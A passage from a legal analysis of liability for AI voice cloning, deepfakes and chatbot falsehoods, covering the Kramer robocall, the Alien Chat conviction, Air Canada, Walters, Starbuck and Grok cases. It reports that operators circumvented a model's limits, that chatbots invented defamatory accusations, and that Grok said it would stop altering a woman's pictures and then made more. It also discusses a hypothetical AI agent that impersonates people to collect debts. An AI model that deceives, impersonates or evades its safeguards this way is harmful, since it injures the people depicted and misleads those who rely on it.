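"Innocent agent" fits Carpenter only loosely. The crime was trying to deter people from voting, and Carpenter only made the recording. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," he told the Associated Press. Voice Broadcasting placed the calls, so its role was closer to that of the servant who carries the poisoned cup. Kramer claimed the company also knew nothing. But with his permission, it added a sentence to the end of the recording giving a number to ring to stop further calls. Anyone there who listened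 to the rest should have found it strange that a president was asking his own supporters not to vote.

Kramer's use of helpers had little effect on his guilt, because he had planned everything. It mattered more as a source of evidence. Carpenter, the magician, went to a reporter in February 2024, and Kramer publicly took responsibility three days after the story appeared, although investigators were already tracing the calls through the phone companies. An AI agent with a voice-cloning tool and a phone line could now do the work of both Carpenter and the calling company. No human helper could then come forward, and the case would depend on whatever records the agent and its operator had kept.

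### The criminal trial

In May 2024 the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate, one of each for every resident named in the case, across four counties. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanour up to one. The cases later went to a single trial on 11 charges of each kind (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

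The felony charge against Kramer looked strong. The New Hampshire General Court's *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression* defines voter suppression as "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" by deceptive or misleading means. Because an attempt is enough, the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had been kept from voting. Kramer had also written the misleading message and chosen its recipients.

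Kramer's lawyers argued mainly that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar, the state had held its primary anyway, and Biden had not put his name on the ballot. The lawyers also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI and called the robocall "my one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

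On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded them. His claim that he was staging a public warning is legally relevant only if it means he did not want anyone to stay at home, since a good motive does not excuse a deliberate attempt to deter voters. He also kept quiet for a month afterwards and asked a helper to delete the emails, which a person staging a public warning has no obvious reason to do.

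The impersonation charge had another weakness, although the reports of the trial do not mention the defence using it. The New Hampshire General Court's *Impersonation of Candidates* applies to a person who "places a telephone call" and during it falsely represents "himself or herself" as a candidate. Those words describe someone imitating a candidate's voice on the phone, but Kramer did not dial or speak. A prosecutor could reply that a person can place a call through a company and represent himself as someone else through a recording, but a jury might find that a strained reading of a criminal law.

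### The fine and the civil judgment

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which applied whether or not the primary counted. The Act prohibits causing a caller-ID service to transmit misleading information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The content of the call is not part of the violation, so the fine was for displaying Sullivan's number, and the cloned voice was evidence of Kramer's intent. The Act would not have applied if he had displayed his own number.

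The FCC's rule covers people who "directly, or indirectly" cause a false number to appear, so it did not matter that Voice Broadcasting had entered the number. The FCC also did not have to show that the calls had fooled anyone, because the Act requires only an intent to deceive. It imposed a fine of $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was so serious. Lingo settled separately for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

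Kramer has refused to pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the US Supreme Court held on 4 June 2026 that FCC penalty orders are not binding by themselves. To enforce one, the Department of Justice must sue within five years and win before a jury, which gives no weight to the FCC's findings. The deadline for suing Kramer is the end of September 2029, and he has no legal duty to pay until the department wins.

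The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and three voters who had received the call also sued Kramer and the three companies. The companies settled. Kramer never responded, so the court treated the facts alleged against him as conceded. A magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found him liable on all four claims. One was for attempting to intimidate or coerce voters, and another was for calling homes with an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent. The other two came from New Hampshire's rules on political calls, one of which forbids knowingly misrepresenting where such a call comes from. That rule fits the robocall much better than the candidate-impersonation offence because it applies no matter whom the caller pretends to be.

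On the claim about artificial voices, the magistrate judge accepted that Kramer had not dialled the numbers, but held him liable because the companies that did were his legal agents. That reasoning would not work if an AI agent had placed the calls, because software cannot be a legal agent. A court would have to find that Kramer had placed the calls himself, using the AI agent as his instrument. That finding would not be difficult to make against someone who had supplied the script, the call list and the time of the calls.

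All three voters had realised that the call was fake and had voted. They still won because these laws set fixed sums. Each voter was entitled to $2,500, which the court could triple because Kramer had acted knowingly. In November 2025 the district judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country (Insurance Journal, 2025). Fixed sums help victims of impersonation in general, since many feel wronged but cannot prove a financial loss.

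Kramer said he had not responded to the lawsuit because a jury had already acquitted him, but the court entered his default in August 2024, more than nine months before the verdict. The acquittal would not have protected him anyway, because the civil claims rested on different laws and a lower standard of proof. The judgment is weak as a precedent because nobody argued Kramer's side. American courts disagree about whether private plaintiffs can sue under the Voting Rights Act's section on voter intimidation, and the magistrate judge assumed, without deciding, that they can.

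All these proceedings started from the same facts, most of which Kramer had stated himself. They ended differently mainly because each law required proof of something different. Whether the primary was a real election could decide the felony charge, but it was irrelevant to liability for using a false phone number. The standard of proof probably mattered less, because little about his conduct was in dispute.

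### Lies told for money

Fraud law would have been little use against Kramer because he wanted to influence voters. England's Fraud Act 2006 covers only gains and losses of money or other property, and American wire fraud has a similar limit.

Most criminals who clone voices want money. In an early reported case, from 2019, the head of a British energy firm sent about 220,000 euros to a supplier in Hungary after a call from what sounded like his boss at the German parent company, the firm's insurer told *The Wall Street Journal*. The likely offences in such a case are clear, but finding the caller is difficult.

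Under section 2 of the Fraud Act, the false representation can be made to a machine, so using a cloned voice to pass a bank's automated identity check can be fraud even if no human hears it. Section 7 makes it a separate offence to make or supply an article, including software, knowing that it is designed for fraud or intending it to be used for fraud. Someone who cloned a voice for a fraudster, knowing what the fraudster planned, could commit that offence without taking part in the fraudulent call.

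The US wire fraud statute applies to anyone who devises a scheme to defraud and transmits writing, pictures or sounds to carry it out, or causes someone else to transmit them. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant who uses a material lie to obtain money can be guilty even if the victim does not end up poorer. That would help a prosecutor where the money was already owed, as in the debt-collection example.

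Someone who knowingly uses another person's "means of identification" while committing wire fraud can also be guilty of aggravated identity theft, which adds two years to the sentence. A name or a voice print can be a means of identification. The Supreme Court has held that the defendant must know the identity belongs to a real person and, in *Dubin v. United States* (2023), that the misuse of that identity must be at the heart of the fraud. A fraudulent call that imitates a finance director's voice easily meets the second condition.

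### Laws about the likeness itself

Newer laws criminalise making or using a deepfake for certain harmful purposes. Pennsylvania's digital-forgery law, in force since September 2025, makes it a crime to pass off a forged digital likeness of a person as genuine with intent to defraud or injure, and a felony if the aim is to get money or property. New Hampshire passed a law after the robocall that, since January 2025, has made it a felony to make or distribute a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to harm that person's finances or reputation. That law probably would not have covered Kramer, whose targets were the people who answered the phone.

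The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has prohibited impersonating governments and businesses under a rule in effect since April 2024. The rule covers posing as a business or one of its officers, which would include a customer's finance director. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to impersonating any individual, and to companies that supply goods or services when they have reason to know that an impersonator will use them. The rule is civil, and the FTC can seek penalties only from those who knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that their conduct was prohibited.

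In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending the Copyright Act to give people a right to object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face or voice without consent, with exceptions for satire and parody. The person imitated would not have to prove that the publisher meant to deceive anyone. But the right applies to making imitations available to the public, so it might not cover a single private phone call.

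### Intimate images

Legislators have moved fastest on sexual images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became American law in May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. The Act makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" certain intimate images of an identifiable person, including a "digital forgery" made with AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that Congress did not define "knowingly" or "publish".

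The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires the prosecution, in a case about a forged image of an adult, to prove that the person did not consent to its publication, that they had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The prosecution must also prove either that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused harm, so a publisher who meant no harm can still be convicted. If the person depicted is a child, the prosecution must instead prove an intention such as humiliating the child or arousing sexual desire.

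James Strahler, an Ohio man, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He received 15 years in prison, but that sentence covers all his offences, and publishing forgeries alone carries at most two or three years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Responsibility was easy to assign because Strahler chose the victims and posted the images himself. The U.S. Department of Justice also cited the Act when it announced the seizure of CFAKE.com, a website that published sexual forgeries of famous women.

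The American offence applies from publication, but in England and Wales it has been a crime since February 2026 to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. That offence came into force weeks after an outcry over sexualised images that users had made with the chatbot Grok. A companion offence covers intentionally requesting such an image, whether or not anyone produces it. This suits AI tools because a prosecutor does not have to decide whether the user or the software "created" the picture. The request offence does not cover someone whose AI agent makes an intimate image that nobody asked for.

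### Comparing the laws

The last column of the table gives the most likely answer where courts have not yet decided a case involving an AI agent.

| Law | Forbidden act | State of mind | Through another person or by software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud Act 2006, section 2 (UK, except Scotland) | Making a false representation | Dishonesty, knowledge that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intent to gain or cause loss | Both, if the person behind it has this state of mind |
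| Wire fraud (US) | Transmitting words, images or sounds to carry out a fraud, or causing this | Intent to defraud someone of money or property | Both, because "causing" is enough |
| Aggravated identity theft (US) | Using another person's identity during a listed felony | Knowledge that the identity belongs to a real person | Both, but the defendant must know about the use |
| Voter suppression (New Hampshire) | Attempting to deter a voter by deception | Knowledge | Probably both |
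| Impersonating a candidate (New Hampshire) | Placing a call and posing as a candidate in it | Not stated in the offence's main wording | Doubtful, because the wording describes a human caller |
| Truth in Caller ID Act (US, civil use) | Causing a false number to appear | Knowledge, and intent to defraud, harm or obtain something wrongfully | Both, because the FCC's rule covers indirect causes |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Publishing an intimate image or forgery | Knowledge; for adults also intent to harm or actual harm; for children a specified intent | Both, but doubtful if no human knew of the image |
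| Intimate-image offences (England and Wales) | Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | Intention, without a reasonable belief in consent | A request to software probably counts; an image nobody wanted does not |
| FTC impersonation rule (US, civil) | Falsely posing as a business, a government body or one of their officers | None for a breach; actual or implied knowledge for penalties | Probably both |
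| Digital forgery (Pennsylvania) | Passing off a forged likeness as genuine | Intent to defraud or injure, or knowingly assisting a fraud | Both, if the person behind it has this state of mind |
| Danish proposal (civil) | Publishing a realistic imitation without consent | None for removal | Both |

The wording of the forbidden act is rarely an obstacle to liability. Most of these laws either use the word "cause" or describe something that people have long done through messengers and machines. Only the candidate-impersonation offence is written so narrowly that it may not cover a recording played by someone else. If a person gave only a vague instruction, most cases would depend on whether that person had the state of mind the law requires.

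### Convicted for what a chatbot wrote

Criminal convictions over text that a model wrote and no human reviewed are rare. In one case, the Xuhui District court in Shanghai convicted two men behind Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit in September 2025. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months.

The two men, usually called the app's developers, operated the service using a large language model that someone else had trained. The app had more than 100,000 registered users. Investigators examined 12,495 passages of conversation from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 as obscene. Although the defendants had not written those passages, they had written the standing instructions sent to the model with every conversation. The court found that they had worded these instructions to get around the model's built-in limits, and it treated the defendants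 as the producers of the resulting content.

The defence argued that the instructions were meant to make the companions more lifelike, and that the users had led the conversations towards sex. The appeal opened at Shanghai's First Intermediate People's Court in January 2026 and adjourned that day without a ruling.

In terms of the debt-collection example, the defendants fell between version A, where the owner ordered the impersonation, and version B, where he knew about an earlier one and let the AI agent keep running. They asked for a kind of output without choosing any particular sentence. This makes the case a useful comparison for an operator whose standing instructions encourage an AI agent to pretend to be real people, even if they name nobody. But the case concerned obscenity, which is unlawful because of its content, so prosecutors could prove much of their case from the transcripts.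 A false statement in a phone call is fraud only if somebody behind it was dishonest, and the transcript will not always prove that.

### The debt-collection example under these laws

Version A is fraud under English law, and it would also be wire fraud if the call had happened in the United States. The owner could then face the extra two years for aggravated identity theft, because he chose a real finance director and used that person's name and voice to get the money. In Pennsylvania, the digital-forgery law would also apply. The Danish proposal might not apply, since only one clerk heard the imitation.

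Kramer's case suggests that clear proof of who ordered the call would not guarantee a conviction in version A. Kramer was acquitted even though he was open about what he had done. The owner could still argue that he was not dishonest, because the debt was real.

In version B, the English fraud charge would still depend on whether the owner, having read the logs, meant the AI agent to keep lying. An American prosecutor would have to argue that the owner joined a scheme to defraud by leaving the agent running. Identity theft would be harder still to prove, because the owner would need to have known that the agent was using a real person's identity on the later call, and the logs covered only the earlier one. The FTC's rule would be simpler to apply, since the agency could argue that the firm itself had posed as a customer's officer, and the logs would help to show the knowledge required for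 a penalty.

In Version C, where the owner forbade deception and had no warning, the owner commits none of the criminal offences in the table that concern deception for money. The FTC's rule might still apply, because breaching it does not require a guilty mind. A court would first have to treat the AI agent's call as the firm's own, which is a fairly natural step if software is an instrument of the business that uses it. The FTC could then seek an order against further impersonations, and perhaps money for the customer, without accusing the owner of fraud. None of the English laws in the table gives a regulator a similar power.

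## Civil suits over what models say and depict, 2023 to 2026

The person harmed may still sue when no prosecutor or regulator can act. Claimants since 2023 have included a radio host, a political activist and women whose photographs a chatbot had sexualised. Most of the legal wrongs they rely on are much older than computers. The law on those wrongs assumes that somebody chose to publish a statement and, in many cases, knew or should have known it was false, but a chatbot's words usually reach a reader before any employee of the company has seen them.

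### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation is a false statement that damages a person's reputation. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists what a claimant must show in Delaware. The statement must be defamatory, refer to the claimant and cause injury, and the defendant must have published it to a third party who can understand why it is defamatory. "Publishing" means communicating the statement to anyone other than the claimant, so one reader can be enough.

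American law also requires fault. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Public figures must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one.

In England, the claimant must show that the statement identified them, that it reached a third party and that it caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025). The claimant does not have to prove that the statement was false or that the publisher was careless, and a defendant who says it was true has to prove it. An English case about a chatbot is therefore likely to depend on who published the words, while an American one may depend on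 what the company knew.

Deceit requires a dishonest statement that the defendant intended the victim to rely on, and the victim must have relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. If the defendant honestly believed the statement but was careless, the claim is for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care.

Claims over a person's likeness vary more from place to place. In California, a claimant must generally show that the defendant used their identity without consent, benefited from it and harmed them. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Bette Midler turned down a car advertisement, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeal court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful. That reasoning easily covers a cloned voice, but only if the public would recognise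 the voice.

Less famous people have had some success in New York. Two voice actors alleged that Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, had bought recordings from them under false pretences and cloned their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge let them pursue claims under the state's law on commercial use of a person's name, picture or voice. English law gives people no general right to control the use of their image. A celebrity can sue if a product falsely appears to have her endorsement, but this is little help to a finance director unknown to the public.

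### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares while booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. It wrongly told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the website gave the correct rule, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

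To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care and negligently made a misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The tribunal found a duty because he was the airline's customer. It also found his reliance reasonable, because the airline never explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

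Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Courts had long taken the same view of simpler machines. In 1972 an American court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, and a Canadian judge later wrote that "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question."

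Sookman gives two reasons to rely less on *Moffatt*, which is often cited as the first ruling on what an AI chatbot says. First, Air Canada offered no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, so the tribunal never had to decide how much care is enough. A company that could show months of testing might have won. Second, a Canadian Bar Association article reported that the chatbot had not been developed with AI.

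The Air Canada case is also a limited guide to impersonation, because the chatbot represented Air Canada and the people using it had good reason to think so. When a company's AI agent poses as someone from a different company, the victim relies on the other company's authority. This is similar to *Armagas*, where an employer was not liable for a manager's lie about what he had power to approve.

### A false accusation with one reader

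Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights campaigner, brought the first well-known defamation suit over a chatbot's output. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes how it arose. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was writing about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he gave it a link to the whole document, ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not open the link. Riehl kept asking, and it eventually invented a summary in which Walters was the foundation's treasurer and was accused of embezzlement. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl, who knew the case and was on the foundation's board, established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

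Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. First, no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as stating actual facts, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could not read the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl himself had not believed it. Second, Walters could not show that OpenAI had acted with negligence or actual malice. Third, he had conceded at his deposition that the output had done him no damage.

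Walters's best argument was about the warnings. His brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip" who passes on a rumour after admitting that it may not be true. The comparison has some force, since a newspaper that prints a rumour cannot normally escape liability by adding that it has not checked it. But Riehl was a difficult reader to build a claim on, because he had seen the warnings and already knew the facts.

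On negligence, Walters argued that OpenAI should not have released a product that it knew would invent things. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters also offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done, and did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.

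Goldman (2025), a law professor, thinks in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the defamation claim against OpenAI was too weak to settle much, but he still sees two awkward consequences of the court's reasoning. If general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, no claim of this kind will succeed. And if the standard of care is whatever the industry does, OpenAI will nearly always meet it because it largely sets the standard, while smaller companies may not.

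The outcome would have been less certain if Riehl had published the accusation. Walters could then have sued the newspaper or website, whose editors would have had to explain why they relied on a chatbot. AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, considers this distinction between published and unpublished output good policy because it encourages developers to warn users and makes publishers check. The distinction works less well when a model's output reaches the public without passing through a human.

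The ruling may also become less convincing over time. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing on the media-law blog Inforrm, points out that the more people trust chatbots, the harder it becomes to argue that a reasonable user would not believe one. She still expects an English claimant on similar facts to fail, because it is hard to show serious reputational harm when the only reader disbelieved the statement. Chatbots also give different people different answers to similar questions, so a claimant may struggle to prove how many others saw the same false statement.

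### Starbuck and the chatbot's confession

Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, had much more to present to a judge. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day and corresponded with him by email. He complained on X again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

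Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini, but Starbuck says the problem continued. In July and August 2025 he sent two letters that reached the company's legal department, and he is suing over 22 statements from the following weeks. Google's chatbots produced text saying, for example, that he had raped a minor, shot a man in the leg and abused an ex-wife who does not exist, sometimes citing invented sources. Google does not argue that any of this is true.

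An activist sued Google for $15 million in October 2025 over false claims generated by its AI. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, Google's spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned errors in Bard that the company had addressed in 2023. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case.

The ruling decides only that Starbuck may go on to collect evidence. At this stage a Delaware judge must accept a claimant's factual allegations and let the case proceed if success is possible, even if unlikely. Google had agreed to assume, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory. It disputed whether anyone else had received the statements, whether it had acted with actual malice, and whether Starbuck had suffered damage. Damage was the easiest point for Starbuck, because emotional distress was enough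 and he described fearing attacks on his family.

To show publication, Starbuck said that two people had approached him after reading false claims about him, and that his children and colleagues had received such claims too. He also cited the chatbot's own statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on the output of a chatbot he described as habitually false. Adams answered that it was at least possible that the system tracked its users and had counted correctly. She also rejected Google's reliance on *Walters*, because Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, and because the Georgia court had judged the warnings after seeing evidence of who received them and when.

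The argument over actual malice matters more for other cases. A court has to attribute that state of mind to the people responsible for the publication. Starbuck had two theories about how to do that when no employee had written or read the words.

One theory of liability relies on notice, since Starbuck had told Google that its chatbots were producing lies about him and they continued to do so. If his letters listed the same accusations and reached people who could have stopped them but did not act, those people knew the statements were false while Google's system was still publishing them. Walters lost because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular output would probably be false, and such letters would supply that kind of evidence against Google.

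Starbuck still has much to prove. The judge had not seen what the letters contained and accepted only that they might have identified the same statements. She treated his 2023 complaints, which concerned Bard and different falsehoods, as weaker support, but did not disregard them because Google had folded Bard into Gemini. Google will also argue that a legal department does not control a chatbot's answers. The theory has practical limits too. A company told that its chatbot falsely accuses a man of rape can probably block answers on that subject, but would find it harder to predict that the chatbot will next accuse him of shooting somebody.

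Starbuck's other theory is that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams thought this "sensational", but would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the system could examine its own design and report on it accurately.

This theory looks much weaker. A language model generates plausible text, including about itself, and a user who keeps asking whether it is biased can often get it to agree. The model cannot look up why it gave an answer or how many people saw it unless its developer has given it access to design documents or usage records. The confession may lead Starbuck's lawyers to ask for the documents that would show whether there was any such design, but it is unlikely to carry much weight at trial without them.

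Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements and later dropped the case. No American court has yet held a developer liable in a contested defamation trial based on notice alone.

### The Taskforce's tests for England

English courts have not decided a comparable case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, which excludes vicarious liability for AI systems, suggests how the courts might approach false statements.

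For defamation, the Taskforce first planned to sort people into primary publishers, who create a statement, and secondary publishers, who pass on what others created. It could not say where the maker of an autonomous system belonged. Under its final version, the test is instead whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, this is more likely if somebody manually reviewed the output before it went out, or if the defendant deliberately used AI to publish statements to the public as part of its business, as a news site with automated articles does.

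A developer that has only licensed its model to someone else is less likely to count as a publisher. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) argues that it might still be one if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. This resembles Starbuck's argument from notice, except that in England the complaint would help to show that the developer was a publisher at all, and the claimant would not then have to prove that anyone knew the statement was false.

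The test could discourage businesses from checking their chatbots' output, since checking makes them easier to sue for what they miss. The defences, by contrast, encourage checking. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that several common ones will not be available for statements written wholly by AI without human review. For example, someone who relies on the defence of publication in the public interest must have reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest, which is difficult if nobody read the statement. Website operators have a separate defence for what visitors post, but it assumes a human "poster" to whom they can forward a complaint.

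Deceit is harder to prove. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the Taskforce's view that a person is liable in deceit for an AI system's representation only if they had sufficient knowledge of the system's parameters and intended others to act on the representation, or were reckless about its truth. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that nobody needs to have read the particular message, but a human must have been sufficiently involved in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment.

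Suppose a retailer instructs its sales chatbot to tell every customer, falsely, that only two items remain in stock. The retailer commits deceit even if no employee reads the chats, because it knows what the chatbot will say and wants customers to act on it. If the retailer instructs the chatbot only to sell as many items as possible, and the chatbot invents the shortage, the retailer did not know about the false statement. The claimant would then have to show recklessness, which in deceit means not caring whether a statement is true, while failing to think about whether it is true is only negligence.

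A claimant first has to show whose statement it was. Enyo Law notes that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person. The Taskforce thinks a business is responsible if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it, represents that the answers are correct, or adopts them. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to have made the statement. Someone who passes on text while making clear that an AI system wrote it, and who has no view about its accuracy, probably takes no responsibility for it. *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) argues that autonomous AI challenges this area of law more deeply, because the law's principles depend on human intention and agency.

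The Taskforce left out intellectual property and data protection, so its statement barely covers fake pictures of real people, which had caused a large dispute the previous winter.

### Grok's replies to strangers' photographs

A year after the Taskforce began its work in December 2024, xAI gave its chatbot, Grok, a new image-editing feature on X, the social network xAI also owned. A user could reply to a woman's photograph, tag Grok and type a line such as "put her in a bikini". Grok altered the picture and posted the result from its own account in the same public thread. Using the feature did not require any skill, a copy of the photograph or the woman's consent.

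The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the eleven days from 29 December. It estimated that about three million of the total were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The campaign group did not look at the requests behind the images, so its figure includes pictures of people who do not exist and does not show how many real women were affected.

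On 9 January 2026 X limited the feature in replies to paying subscribers. A few days later it announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The speed of the change is relevant to fault because it suggests the company could have restricted the feature earlier.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with xAI's founder Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York that month. She alleges Grok's account told her it would stop altering her pictures and then produced more, including one based on a photograph of her at 14. xAI countersued in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. Another woman filed a proposed class action in California on behalf of people whose pictures Grok had altered in the same way.

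Defamation does not suit such claims well, because the harm does not depend on anyone being fooled. Anyone reading the thread could see the request and the edited picture together, so a court might hold, as in *Walters*, that no reasonable viewer would take the picture as fact. St. Clair's lawyers argue instead that Grok is an unreasonably dangerous product and a public nuisance. Those claims focus on how xAI designed the system rather than on what anyone knew about one picture.

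Regulators acted at about the same time. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general began an investigation two days later and soon afterwards ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The European Commission began proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. These authorities can examine whether a company assessed and reduced a risk, so they do not have to show that someone intended each picture. The users who typed the requests may have committed the intimate-image offences described earlier, but prosecutors would have to identify them one by one.

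### Who creates the content

In the United States, a company facing such claims can try to invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider", which means anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. X is therefore generally protected from defamation claims over lies that its users write. For AI, the question is whether a chatbot's answer is another person's information or the company's own.

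Most of the argument about Section 230 favours claimants. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion of Starbuck's case, the law professor Eugene Volokh and a colleague explain why they think the statute does not protect AI-generated content. Riehl supplied a link and a request, and ChatGPT produced the accusation against Walters. OpenAI won that case on other grounds, and Section 230 was not among Google's three arguments to Judge Adams.

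The defence has a stronger argument with Grok, because the user asked for exactly what was wrong with the picture. xAI could argue that it provided a neutral tool that the user used to create the image, as people do with photo-editing software. In 2008 a federal appeal court drew a similar distinction in a case against Roommates.com. It held that the website was not protected for housing profiles built from its own compulsory questions about sex and sexual orientation, but was protected for what users wrote unprompted in a comments box. The test was whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful.

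Under that test, the user's request does not obviously protect xAI. The words "in part" allow more than one creator, and although the user asked for a bikini, the software produced the body in the picture and Grok's account posted it. The neutral-tool argument weakens as the user specifies less. If someone asks an AI agent to collect an unpaid invoice and the agent invents a lie to do it, the lie could not have come from anyone else.

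Section 230 does not protect anyone from federal criminal law, though prosecutors would still have to prove the required state of mind. In a civil suit, the claimant needs a valid claim whether or not Section 230 applies, and Walters did not have one.

### User, operator and developer

The four suits involve quite different users, and in none of them did the claimant sue the person who typed the request.

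| Case | What the user wanted | Defendant's role | Who saw the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Correct information about fares | Operator | The customer | Airline liable for negligent misrepresentation |
| *Walters* | A summary of a real lawsuit | Developer and operator | One journalist, who disbelieved it | OpenAI won |
| *Starbuck* | Unclear from the complaint | Developer and operator | At least two people, and allegedly millions | Claim survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
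| St. Clair's suit | A sexualised picture of her | Developer and operator | Anyone reading the thread | Filed in January 2026; xAI countersued |

Moffatt was both the user and the victim. Riehl was an honest user and the only person who read the accusation, though he could have become a defendant if he had repeated it. Grok's users wanted the harm and are the most blameworthy people in these cases. They are also the least practical to sue, since many are anonymous and few could pay much.

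The operator is the easiest defendant to identify, because it offered the chatbot to the public and can usually switch it off. It may end up paying for other people's mistakes. A&O Shearman describes businesses that build services on another company's model as a "squeezed middle", liable to their own customers but often unable to recover the cost under their contract with the model's developer.

These cases reveal less about developers, because OpenAI, Google and xAI each both trained the model and ran the service. A company that only licenses its model is in a different position. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that greater autonomy generally makes a developer more likely to be liable. But greater autonomy can make a claim in deceit harder to prove, since the developer knows less about what the system will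 tell people.

### The debt-collection example in a civil court

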